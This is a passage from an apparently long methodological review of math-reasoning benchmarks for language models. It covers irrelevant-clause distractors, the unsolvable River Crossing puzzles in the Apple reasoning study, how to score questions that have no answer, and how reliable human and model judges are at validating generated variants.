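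Both auditors may still have removed questions that were fair but difficult. GPT-5.5 rejected the clause "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", which is irrelevant if the question gives the bags' current weight. It is hard to see why this clause failed when a clause about Luis's three unpaid days off in February passed in a question about a later total.

An example from the original paper might have failed the audit for the same reason. Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291. The question asks what he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. This is clearly wrong because the question gives current prices and asks for the current cost. A filter that excluded such questions would hide a real weakness.

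Using language models as auditors makes this more likely, because an auditor may call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that it misleads a solver. The questions that pass would then be the ones models find easy. The auditors' labels would match the solvers' errors partly because auditors and solvers share a weakness, so the match would not be independent evidence that the rejected questions were faulty.

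In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models lost accuracy and reasoned at greater length as distractors became more similar to the question. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), all six models did worse as the number of irrelevant statements rose from 1 to 15, and the decline was steeper for problems that needed more steps. If the distractors in both studies really were irrelevant, the near-zero drop in the re-run applies to single, easily dismissed clauses, not to irrelevant information in general.

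The re-run makes it likely that ambiguous clauses caused a substantial part of GPT-4o's drop. We cannot tell from it how large that part was, because the rejected questions include both faulty questions and fair ones that models got wrong.

### A reasoning error or a sensible reading?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a reader may infer from the mention of a detail. *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* describes the cooperative principle, by which listeners expect speakers to be relevant, truthful and informative. On this view, a reader can reasonably ask why the question mentions that five kiwis are small if their size doesn't affect the answer.

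*Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues, 2024) defends a general version of this view, arguing that people write mathematics for other people, so details with no logical role can still convey something. In one experiment, GPT-4o turned equations into word problems and then tried to recover the equations from the text. It recovered the original order 52% of the time and the reverse order 0.2% of the time, so the word problems carried information beyond the calculation. But the experiment did not include irrelevant clauses, and it does not show that subtracting the kiwis is sensible.

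The expectation that a question's details are relevant is a weak defence of subtracting the five small kiwis. It gives a reader reason to think that they matter somehow, but not that Oliver no longer has them. To reach 185, a reader has to assume that he threw them away or that small kiwis don't count, and neither assumption is in the question. In the response that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, o1-mini subtracts the five without stating any such assumption.

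Another of the paper's examples is more open to interpretation. A customer buys 10 loaves of sourdough at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins if the customer plans to give three of the loaves and two of the muffins to charity. The donation doesn't change what the customer paid, so the answer is $60. Both o1 models compared only the items left after the donation and answered $39. The extra information is a condition in the question, which gives a reader more reason to use it. The literal reading is still better, but some careful people might choose the models' reading.

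Psychologists have had a similar argument, still unsettled, about whether irrelevant details affect people's judgements because people assume those details are relevant. People often make less extreme judgements when useful information comes with irrelevant details, which is known as the dilution effect. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, found that this did not happen when they gave participants reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found little or no support for the idea that assumed relevance explains the effect.

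Research on schoolchildren is also mixed. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems difficult, reports that extra information lowers accuracy because pupils believe they should use every number. But in *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems*, pupils in grades 3 to 6 did not find problems with irrelevant numbers significantly harder than standard ones. The first finding would not make the same error acceptable in a model, since a teacher would still mark a child wrong for using an irrelevant number.

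### What human answers would settle

Adults could answer the re-run's questions, each seeing a given question either with or without its distractor. The sample should include distractors that both auditors accepted, that only one accepted and that both rejected. If nearly everyone still gives the answer in the key when the distractor is present, the question is valid and a model that misses it made an error. If many people give the same alternative answer, the question may not be well-defined.

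This would require several readers per question. Even if 20 readers all agree with the answer key, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar readers who would disagree is about 14%. People also misread questions, so a split does not prove that both answers are acceptable. After answering, participants could see the competing answer and say whether it is also defensible. This would separate those who realise they misread the question from those who can justify their answer from the text and have found an ambiguity.

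A second comparison would test the conversational explanation. Half of the people and half of the model runs would receive a warning that some information may be irrelevant. Ivanova and colleagues also suggest trying this instruction on models. If the warning removes most of the errors, the expectation of relevance probably caused them. If a model still subtracts the small kiwis after the warning, that expectation is a poor explanation for its error.

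In the original experiments, eight solved examples with irrelevant statements did not help two small models from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, although the examples should have given the models much the same information as a warning. This weakly supports Mirzadeh and colleagues' view of those models, but a model may follow an explicit instruction more reliably than it infers a rule from examples.

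## Questions with no solution, by accident and by design, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, eight months after GSM-Symbolic, several of the same Apple researchers published another widely debated test of reasoning. It used puzzles instead of word problems, and some of the puzzles had no solution.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four puzzles that get harder as disks, blocks, counters or people are added. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked "generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond that point.

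Puzzles avoid much of the ambiguity of word problems because their rules are explicit and a program can check every move. But a puzzle generator also works by putting numbers into a template, and a new number can make the puzzle impossible to solve, just as a word problem becomes impossible if Alice has 2 apples and must give away 5.

### River Crossing and its limit

In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds up to k people. The boat cannot cross empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues made the puzzle harder by raising N. They set k to 2 for two or three pairs and to 3 for larger numbers of pairs.

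The prompt included the question "How should they cross the river?" and instructions to give a complete list of moves. A simulator carried out the moves one by one and accepted the answer only if every move was legal and everyone reached the other side.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated part of the study. They take the condition for a solution from earlier mathematical papers:

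- With k = 4 or more, the puzzle has a solution for any N.
- With k = 2 or 3, it has a solution only if N is at most 2k − 1.

A two-person boat can get up to three pairs across, and a three-person boat can get up to five across. The original study also used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, which made those puzzles unsolvable.

The limit comes from the number of seats in the boat. If there are agents on both banks, every actor shares a bank with at least one agent and so must be with their own agent. Each bank therefore holds only complete pairs. A crossing that keeps agents on both banks must carry complete pairs, and a boat for three has room for only one. One pair rows over and one pair has to row back, so there is no net progress.

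Progress is possible only when several agents cross together, at the start or at the end. With six pairs and a boat for three, the first group of agents to cross can contain at most three, which leaves at least three pairs on the left bank. Bringing the boat back adds a fourth pair, unless all the agents go back and the process starts again. To finish, at least four agents would have to cross together, but the boat holds only three. With five pairs, only three agents would have to cross together, and they fit. A boat for four can get any number of pairs, N, across in 2N − 3 crossings by repeatedly taking two pairs over and bringing one back.

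### A search that would have caught the error

The researchers did not need to know this rule, because a simple program could have found the impossible puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, describe a later puzzle benchmark that includes River Crossing, and they count its possible states. Each of the 2N people is on one bank or the other, and so is the boat, which gives 2^(2N+1) states, or 8,192 for six pairs. A breadth-first search covers all the states that the players can reach:

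1. Start with everyone and the boat on the left bank.
2. Try every possible boatload, and record each new state that breaks no rule.
3. Do the same from each newly recorded state, until everyone is on the right bank or there are no new states to try.

If the search runs out of states before everyone is across, the puzzle has no solution. With six pairs and a boat for three, each state allows at most 298 boatloads, so the search needs fewer than 2.5 million checks, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

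The real number is much smaller, because an arrangement is safe only if all the agents are on one bank or every pair is together. That leaves 3 × 2^N − 2 safe arrangements for N pairs. With six pairs and two possible positions for the boat, there are 380 safe states. The pairs are also interchangeable, so the program can count the people on each bank without tracking who they are. This reduces the total to 38 states for six pairs and 602 for a hundred, so the same check works on puzzles with far too many states to list in full.

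The simulator could not detect impossible puzzles, because it only checks proposed solutions. If a puzzle is impossible, it rejects every list of moves. In the earlier formula, *e* was 100% and *g* was zero for every puzzle with six or more pairs, so any model would have scored zero on these puzzles.

Other puzzles have similar conditions. Utsho and colleagues also use the water-jug problem, in which the solver has to measure an exact amount with two jugs of fixed size. They state that the target must be no larger than the bigger jug and must be a multiple of the greatest common divisor of the two capacities. Jugs of 4 and 6 litres, for example, can never measure 3 litres. A generator can check this with one line of code before it produces the question.

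### The comment and the reply

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Lawsen pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing on impossible puzzles, and advised researchers to verify that a puzzle has a solution before testing models on it. Lawsen also wrote that the models had received zeros for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gave no examples of such responses. The models may have proposed illegal moves. A response that said only that the puzzle had no solution would have received no credit, because Shojaee and colleagues required a list of moves and filtered out responses in other formats.

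The comment was partly a joke. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen says it was meant as "obvious satire". The Decoder reports that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, dismisses the comment on these grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and writes that what the Apple paper said "still looks to be basically correct", but he does not discuss the impossible puzzles. Lawsen's motives do not affect the objection that those puzzles are impossible, which anyone can confirm with the search.

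In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues restrict River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure", but they do not say that the puzzles they dropped were impossible. They argue that their main finding still holds because most of the models already collapse at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings.

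This defence is fair for the failures at three pairs. That puzzle has a solution and only 44 safe states, so a model that cannot solve it has made a real error. Puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, so the models' zero scores on them don't measure reasoning ability. The amount of working the models produced doesn't measure it either, since giving up early on an impossible puzzle may be sensible.

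The sizes that remain are also too few to show a steady decline with N. Three pairs is the most that can cross in a boat for two, while four pairs use a larger boat that could get more pairs across, so a puzzle with more pairs is not always closer to being impossible.

### What happened on solvable puzzles

In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing using only solvable combinations of pairs and boat size, with 2 to 100 pairs and ten attempts at each combination. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not in the original study. The model had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

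Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs takes careful bookkeeping but almost no search, because a solver can repeat one routine, two pairs over and one pair back, for 197 crossings. The results with a boat for two are more informative, because they suggest that the collapse at three pairs was a weakness of particular models and not of reasoning models in general.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues partly repeat the mistake they set out to correct. To explain why five pairs are so difficult, they say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have more solutions and are easier, but by their own rule those puzzles have no solution.

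The other three puzzles in the Apple study have solutions at every size, so the River Crossing error does not affect them. But the solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were too long for a model to write out in the required form. In this puzzle, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. At that rate, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen, which is over the study's limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the sizes above twelve.

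Length does not explain the failures on smaller stacks, because most models failed before nine disks and the eight-disk solution fits in about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped before they had to. He also reports that, in a few trials, several could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. Writing a well-known program shows that a model has learned the method, but not that it can carry out the steps itself.

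Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the limit on the length of a single response explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working in turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

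The Apple results do not fit a constant error rate per move, although even a 1% rate would let a model complete all 255 moves for eight disks only about 8% of the time. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. Something about the larger puzzles made each move harder for the models, and no flaw in the questions accounts for it.

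### Questions made unanswerable on purpose

The six-pair puzzle would have been a good question if the expected answer had been that it has no solution. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) includes questions that are unanswerable by design in the same test as ordinary rewrites. Golsefid started from the 100 seed questions used in GSM-Symbolic. A language model rewrote them in several ways and at up to five levels of severity, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of the 5,673 candidates, or about 79%.

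A model judge classified 389 of the admitted questions as having no answer. The table shows why they were unanswerable and how well four models detected this: OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini.

| Level | Why the question has no answer | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| 2 | The question relies on fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
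| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| 4 | The question refers to something made up | 33–67% |
| 5 | The premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

One likely reason for the gap between the first and last rows is that the calculation is possible in only one of them. If Alice gives away "some" of her apples, a solver has no number to subtract, but if she has 2 apples and gives away 5, it can still subtract. Golsefid found that the models usually did the arithmetic on impossible premises and returned a number.

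Golsefid told the models to return a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged them from objecting, but they still objected to more than nine in ten of the questions with missing information. A bigger concern is that some questions with impossible premises may have answers, because a solver could reasonably treat a premise like a week of eight days as hypothetical. People would need to check these questions before treating a 7% score as a 93% failure rate.

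The percentages also include partial credit. The judge gave 1 for rejecting the question, 0.75 for expressing uncertainty, 0.25 for neither flagging the problem nor giving an answer, and 0 for a confident answer. Phi-4-mini may therefore have earned part of its 47% with responses that only failed to reach a conclusion. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also one of the models tested, and Golsefid leaves a comparison with human judgements to future work.

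All four models predate 2026, and none was among the strongest available when the study appeared. The results therefore give no direct evidence about current frontier models, which may be much better at noticing an impossible premise.

### How the level numbers shape the results

Golsefid's overall results seem to show that models cope well until the changes become severe. Accuracy holds up fairly well through level 4, but at level 5 o4-mini falls to 65%, from 98% on the unaltered questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash falls to 46%, from 94%.

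For paraphrases or typing errors, a higher level means more of the text has changed, but Golsefid acknowledges that the levels for unanswerable questions only label different types of flaw. She attributes the sharp drop mainly to the impossible premises, which happen to be level 5.

Suppose level 5 contains 200 ordinary rewrites, of which a model solves 97%, and 100 questions with impossible premises, of which it recognises 7%. Its combined score is 67%. If the researcher had instead put the impossible premises at another level and 100 questions with missing information at level 5, and the same model recognised 93% of those, its level 5 score would be about 96% and the sharp drop would appear at the other level.

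The same problem affects what Golsefid calls the collapse point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its score on the unaltered questions. Three of the models "collapse" at level 3 on unanswerable questions, which means only that the third type on the list was the first they handled badly. The collapse point would be useful if the levels were a scale of increasing noise.

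### Irrelevant context after screening

Golsefid also tested irrelevant information, the subject of the NoOp dispute. One set of 605 questions contained additional on-topic but irrelevant sentences, and another set of 737 contained longer padding. For both sets, a program checked that the original quantities remained, and a language model checked that the new text still implied the original. A model judge also had to classify the added material as unnecessary for the answer.

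| Model | Unaltered questions | Irrelevant sentences | Longer padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

The last two columns give more weight to questions whose text changed more, so they are not exactly comparable with the first. Even so, three of the four models lost almost nothing, which fits the small drops on audited distractors in the re-run of GSM-NoOp. GPT-4o-mini lost 21 points on the irrelevant sentences and more on the padding. If the screening worked, valid but irrelevant text can still greatly lower some models' scores.

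GPT-4o-mini was much more sensitive than Phi-4-mini, which is odd because Phi-4-mini is weaker on the unaltered questions. When the scoring program could not find an answer in the requested format, it took the last number in the response, so some of the losses might be extraction errors. Someone would have to read the failed responses to find out.

### How to score questions that have no answer

An unanswerable question needs an answer key that accepts "no solution" and a response format with a place for it. A program that extracts only a number or a list of moves will miss a correct objection. The scorer should also distinguish a claim that no solution exists from a failure to find one. For the six-pair puzzle, "I could not find a way across" is a weaker response than "no sequence of crossings works", and "the list would be too long" is an incorrect diagnosis.

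Where possible, the model should also have to identify the flaw, since otherwise it can earn marks by objecting at random. If a question has an odd premise, the evaluator may also want to accept a conditional answer, such as "192 hours if a week had 8 days, but it has 7". The evaluator should decide whether to accept such answers before seeing the responses.

A test of unanswerable questions also needs answerable ones, since a model that rejects everything would get full marks on the unanswerable ones. The best comparison uses two nearly identical puzzles, such as River Crossing with a three-person boat, which is solvable with five pairs but not with six. The evaluator can then report what share of unsolvable puzzles the model rejects and what share of solvable ones it wrongly rejects.

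A combined score hides this difference. In the following invented example, 90 of 100 questions have an answer, and both models solve every answerable question they attempt.

| | Model that never objects | Model that objects too often |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions solved | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Combined score | 90% | 90% |

Combining scores on answerable and unanswerable questions also distorts a robustness result. Unanswerable questions make up 8.7% of Golsefid's admitted set. If a model solves 97% of both the seeds and the answerable variants but recognises only 60% of the unanswerable ones, the combined score would show a drop of 3.2 points. That drop would reflect a real weakness in recognising unanswerable questions, not sensitivity to rewording. The deleted-condition questions in GSM-Plus distorted GPT-4's measured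 drop in the same way.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. A question such as "How should they cross the river?" implies that there is a way, so a model that tries to answer a faulty question may be following the conversational rules at issue in the NoOp dispute. Evaluators can warn the model that some questions may have no solution, and include the warning with every question so that it does not reveal which ones are flawed.

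Running the test both with and without the warning is more informative than choosing one version. Suppose a model rejects 8% of impossible premises without the warning and 75% with it, while its false objections rise from 1% to 3%. The model can evidently detect most of the flaws but doesn't usually mention them unless warned. If it still rejects only about 8% with the warning, it probably fails to detect most of the flaws even when warned. If false objections rise as fast as correct ones, the warning has only made the model more likely to object, whether or not the question is flawed.

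The results without the warning still matter, because users usually don't know that their question is flawed. Someone who enters the wrong number of apples needs a model that notices the mistake without a warning. The warning can also help evaluators check a benchmark that is supposed to contain only valid questions. If several models independently object to the same question, the evaluator has good reason to check it before counting their responses as errors.

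## Checking variants with people and model judges, 2025 to 2026

A short program can check whether a river-crossing puzzle has a solution, but most benchmark questions are written in ordinary language, so a person or a language model has to read them and judge whether they are valid. People are slower and cost more, and since 2025 researchers have given much of this work to models.

### Variants written by hand

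Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had people write and check every variant. Twelve PhD students took problems from the hardest level of MATH and wrote a simple and a hard variant of each. Both had to stay close to the seed's wording and have a different answer. The simple variant can be solved with the seed's method, usually because only the numbers have changed, but the hard variant needs a different method.

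In one seed question, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in a specific order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

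Each writer double-checked their own work, and another annotator independently checked every answer. The researchers then reviewed every variant on which OpenAI's o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. Checking only disagreements would be weak on its own, but here it followed a check of every question. The final set has 279 seeds, each with a simple and a hard variant. The table shows six of the 18 models tested.

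| Model | Seeds | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Across all 18 models, the drop on simple variants averaged 2.5 points, and the strongest models lost almost nothing. MetaMath's much larger drop probably reflects real memorisation. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on seeds from MATH's training split, which developers can use freely, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on seeds from the test split. Invalid variants can't easily explain this difference, because the same people wrote the variants for both splits.

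The drops on hard variants ranged from 5 to 32 points. For o1-mini, the drop from the seeds was 15.8 points; the paper's abstract gives 16.5, which is the gap between the model's scores on simple and hard variants. Since the writers made the hard variants harder on purpose, these drops do not measure robustness alone. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% to memorised methods or assumptions. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 19% to 64%.

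### Testing a question's conditions one by one

Shen and colleagues turned their classification of flaws into an automatic check called MathQ-Verify. A language model first looks for stray text and language errors, then splits the question into its smallest separate conditions and its goals. It tests each condition alone, then checks whether all the conditions can hold together, and finally whether they are enough to reach every goal.

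A question must pass every test. A question fails if it states that *x* is an even integer and that *x* = 2*k* + 1 for some integer *k*, because each condition is fine alone but no number satisfies both. A question that asks for the sum of a polygon's interior angles without giving the number of sides fails the last test. A question that asks for *x*, given that *x* is an even integer and 2*x* + 3 = 19, passes, and the answer is 8.

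To measure the method's accuracy, at least two experts labeled each of 2,147 machine-written questions. They found 1,299 valid and 848 faulty. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, MathQ-Verify had a precision of 86.7% (the share of accepted questions that were valid) and a recall of 68.9% (the share of valid questions that it accepted). It accepted 137 faulty questions and rejected 404 valid ones. Simply asking DeepSeek-R1 whether each question was correct gave about the same recall but a precision of only 78.0%, or roughly 250 faulty questions accepted. Splitting up the question therefore removed nearly half of the wrongly accepted questions.

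MathQ-Verify does not use the answer key, so it passes a question in which Alice has 9 apples and gives away 4 even if the key is still 3. It also passes a paraphrase that changes the original question's meaning but still makes sense.

### Five judges and a repair loop

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, checked questions and answers together. They started from 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for university students. Some of their variants only rename the variables. Others, which they call kernel variants, change the setting and the answer but keep the plan of the proof. OpenAI's o3 writes a kernel variant in four steps:

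1. It breaks the official solution into linked claims and labels each with its method, such as "square always ≥ 0".
2. It replaces one of the starting objects. For example, *a* + *b* ≥ 2√(*ab*) might become *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2√(*ab* + *ac*).
3. It rebuilds the proof with the new object, following the same plan.
4. It writes a question that the new proof answers.

Five separate runs of o3 then judge the draft. Each sees the original problem and solution, the plan, the new question and the new proof. If any judge objects, o3 patches the draft and the judging starts again. The pipeline accepts a draft after two unanimous rounds in a row and gives up after 15 rounds. People then audit 10% of the accepted variants.

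The judges have a proof to follow, so they don't need to be able to solve the problem and are less likely to reject a variant for being hard. The pipeline accepted 987 drafts without repair and the other 64 after repairs, so it discarded none. The human audit of about 105 variants found no substantive errors, which puts the invalid rate below roughly 3% if the auditors noticed every fault.

The paper makes a far stronger claim, that the chance of a flawed draft getting through is below one in ten billion. It assumes that each judge wrongly accepts a flawed draft 4% of the time, so that all ten judgements in two rounds are wrong with probability 0.04¹⁰. There are 14 pairs of consecutive rounds, which gives

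chance of acceptance ≤ 14 × 0.04¹⁰

The 4% comes from an audit of 25 rejected drafts, where the researchers found one wrong decision. This audit can measure how often judges raise false alarms, but not how often they accept a flawed draft. The formula also treats ten runs of the same model, with the same information, as independent. If o3 doesn't recognise a certain kind of flaw, all ten runs may well miss it.

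The retries can also let a subtle flaw through. Suppose each judge has a 20% chance of noticing it, and the patches leave it in place. The chance of unanimous approval in the first two rounds is 11%, but the chance of unanimous approval in two consecutive rounds at some point in 15 is 72%. A pipeline could guard against this by sending a repaired draft to new judges who also see the earlier objections.

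Hao and colleagues use no judge for the renamed variants, since renaming cannot change the mathematics. But in a later experiment, when they applied the same rename maps to models' solutions, the program sometimes replaced the article "a" as well as the variable *a*. One result began "coefalpha randomly chosen point".

Across 18 models, accuracy on kernel variants was about 10 points lower than on the seeds. Some variants were harder than their seeds, so the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing any model's results. On the 537 pairs it judged equally difficult, the average drop was 3.4 points. Models also did worse on the seeds in this subset, so their accuracy had less room to fall, but the drop shrank even as a share of seed accuracy, from about 35% to 16%.

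### Checking a variant by solving it

Reversal was the least reliable kind of rewrite in GSM-Plus. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, added a check designed for it:

1. A program hides one number in the seed question and adds the original answer as a known fact.
2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrites the result as a natural question that asks for the hidden number.
3. The same model tries to solve the new question. It returns an answer, or reports that there is no unique answer or that the text gives the hidden number away.
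4. A program accepts the question only if the model's answer equals the hidden number. Otherwise the process starts again, up to a set number of attempts.

The apple problem might become "Alice gives 2 apples to Bob and has 3 left. How many did she start with?" The reversed pizza problem from earlier should fail because it has three answers.

An example in the paper suggests that the check can miss an infeasible question. The original answer was 20, and the answer key for the reversed question gave −1. The tested model calculated −1, objected that "the number of feet cannot be negative", and then gave 20 after a nonsensical calculation. Zhao and colleagues present this as a model returning to a memorised answer, and they may be right, since nothing in the printed working leads to 20. But unless the question allowed for a direction or a loss, the objection was correct and the question should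 not have passed. A verifier that did the subtraction mechanically would have matched the key.

The effects of reversal varied widely. DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored 96.6% on GSM8K seeds and 96.5% on the reversed questions, but fell from 41.8% to 28.9% on AIME 2025. On the same AIME problems, Gemma 3 27B rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. Reversal can make the same problems harder for one model and easier for another, so even if every reversed question were valid, the change in score would not measure robustness alone.

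Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used a solver to check a whole set of variants without filtering any out. They were testing whether models that answered grade-school problems without written reasoning had memorised those problems. For each problem in each of 11 languages, a program changed one number slightly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a paraphrase. A program checked that each paraphrase kept the numbers.

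Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the seed, the number edit and the paraphrase once each. If the rewrites had worked, its answer should have changed after the number edit and stayed the same after the paraphrase. The researchers ran this comparison on 33 sets of problems, one for each combination of language and tested model:

| Rewrite | Intended effect | Same answer as on the seed |
|---|---|---|
| One number changed | Answer changes | 4–16%, and under 10% in most sets |
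| Paraphrase | Answer stays the same | 87–100%, and often above 95% |

Liu and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the number edits left the correct answer unchanged. This can happen when a calculation involves rounding. If Maddy buys pizza for 38 people instead of 37, she still needs 13 pizzas. A model that gives the seed question's answer to such a variant is correct, so the researchers treat their memorisation figures as upper bounds.

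An edited question can be invalid even if the solver's answer changes. If an edit makes Alice give away 6 apples when she has only 5, the answer will probably change, and the edit will look successful. A mismatch on a paraphrase doesn't prove that the paraphrase is faulty either. Gemini got 86% to 100% of the seeds right, depending on the set, so its own mistakes could account for many of the mismatches. Asking it each question several times would have separated occasional slips from consistent differences.

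### How often judges are wrong

Some training methods have a model write its own questions and learn from them, with no human data. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied one such method, R-Zero, using a small Qwen model. The share of the model's questions that were valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% by round five. Of 1,317 faulty questions collected from these rounds, about 56% were contradictory or had no solution, 24% were ambiguous, and 14% lacked information.

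They then trained the model to answer "INVALID" when it found a flaw and tested it on 297 questions it had not trained on. After ten rounds of their method, it caught 86.4% of the faulty questions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty questions rejected and the share of valid questions accepted, was 72.9%, so it must also have rejected about 40% of the valid questions. R-Zero's models, which had no such training, caught 10% to 26% of the faulty questions under the same instructions.

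Most of these labels come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with people reviewing only the cases that the model left unresolved. The error rates therefore mainly measure how often a small judge disagrees with a stronger one. The labels do have some independent support. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired 507 faulty questions in a training set of 1,273, and a model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.5% with the original set. The experts' labels in the MathQ-Verify study are better evidence, and they give similar results for a much larger judge, DeepSeek-R1, which caught 84% of the faulty questions and rejected 31% of the valid ones.

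These rates determine how much a judge improves a set of variants. If *e* is the invalid rate before judging, *d* the share of faulty variants that the judge catches, and *k* the share of valid variants that it keeps, then

invalid rate after judging = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)k]

If 5% of the variants are invalid, filtering with either judge would lower that share to about 1.2% at the rates above. For the 97% model in the earlier examples, the false drop would shrink from 4.35 points to about 1.1. But DeepSeek-R1 would keep only 66% of all the variants, and the small judge would keep only 57%.

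The real improvement may be smaller, because the faults in the expert-labelled set were probably easier than usual for a model to catch. To save the experts' time, Shen and colleagues first used another model to pick out questions that looked faulty, so faults that models tend to miss were less likely to reach the experts. That model also often flagged sound questions. The researchers aimed for a sample in which it had flagged three-quarters of the questions, but the experts found faults in only 40% of the final set.

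### Judges with the same blind spot

If judges made unrelated mistakes, requiring several of them to agree would quickly remove almost every fault. Shen and colleagues tested this by accepting a question only if every judge passed it.

| Judges who must all agree | Faulty questions accepted, of 848 | Valid questions accepted, of 1,299 | Accepted questions that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 895 | 86.7% |
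| 2 | 95 | 815 | 89.6% |
| 3 | 75 | 799 | 91.4% |
| 4 | 59 | 696 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 54 | 660 | 92.4% |

The first two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 137 and 166 faulty questions respectively. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted about 27 of the same questions. They both accepted 95, 3.5 times as many, even though different companies had built them. All five judges accepted 54 faulty questions. With independent errors, all five would have accepted only about six, even if the last three had each passed 60% of faulty questions.

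Some faults are probably hard for any reader to notice, so even unrelated judges will miss the same ones. Using the same model five times makes the judges' mistakes overlap more, because any quirk in how the model reads a sentence affects every vote. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their judges all came from one model family and suggest combining language models with formal checkers.

Combining different kinds of checks is likely to help more than adding votes from the same kind of judge. A solver that isn't given the answer key may catch a wrong answer that a judge reading the worked solution would accept, and a program that tests the numbers may catch a fractional number of people that both would miss. Judges that often disagree can still miss the same errors, so the weak overall agreement between the two auditors in the GSM-NoOp re-run does not show that the questions they both accepted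 were sound.

An evaluator can measure how often model judges miss faults by taking variants that people have confirmed as valid, deleting a condition or altering the answer key in some of them, and counting how many of the altered variants the judges catch. The planted faults should include subtle ones, such as "spent" in place of "had". People should also read a random sample of the variants that every judge accepted, since faults that all the judges missed don't show up in their votes.

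### Solvers that delete hard questions or keep faulty ones

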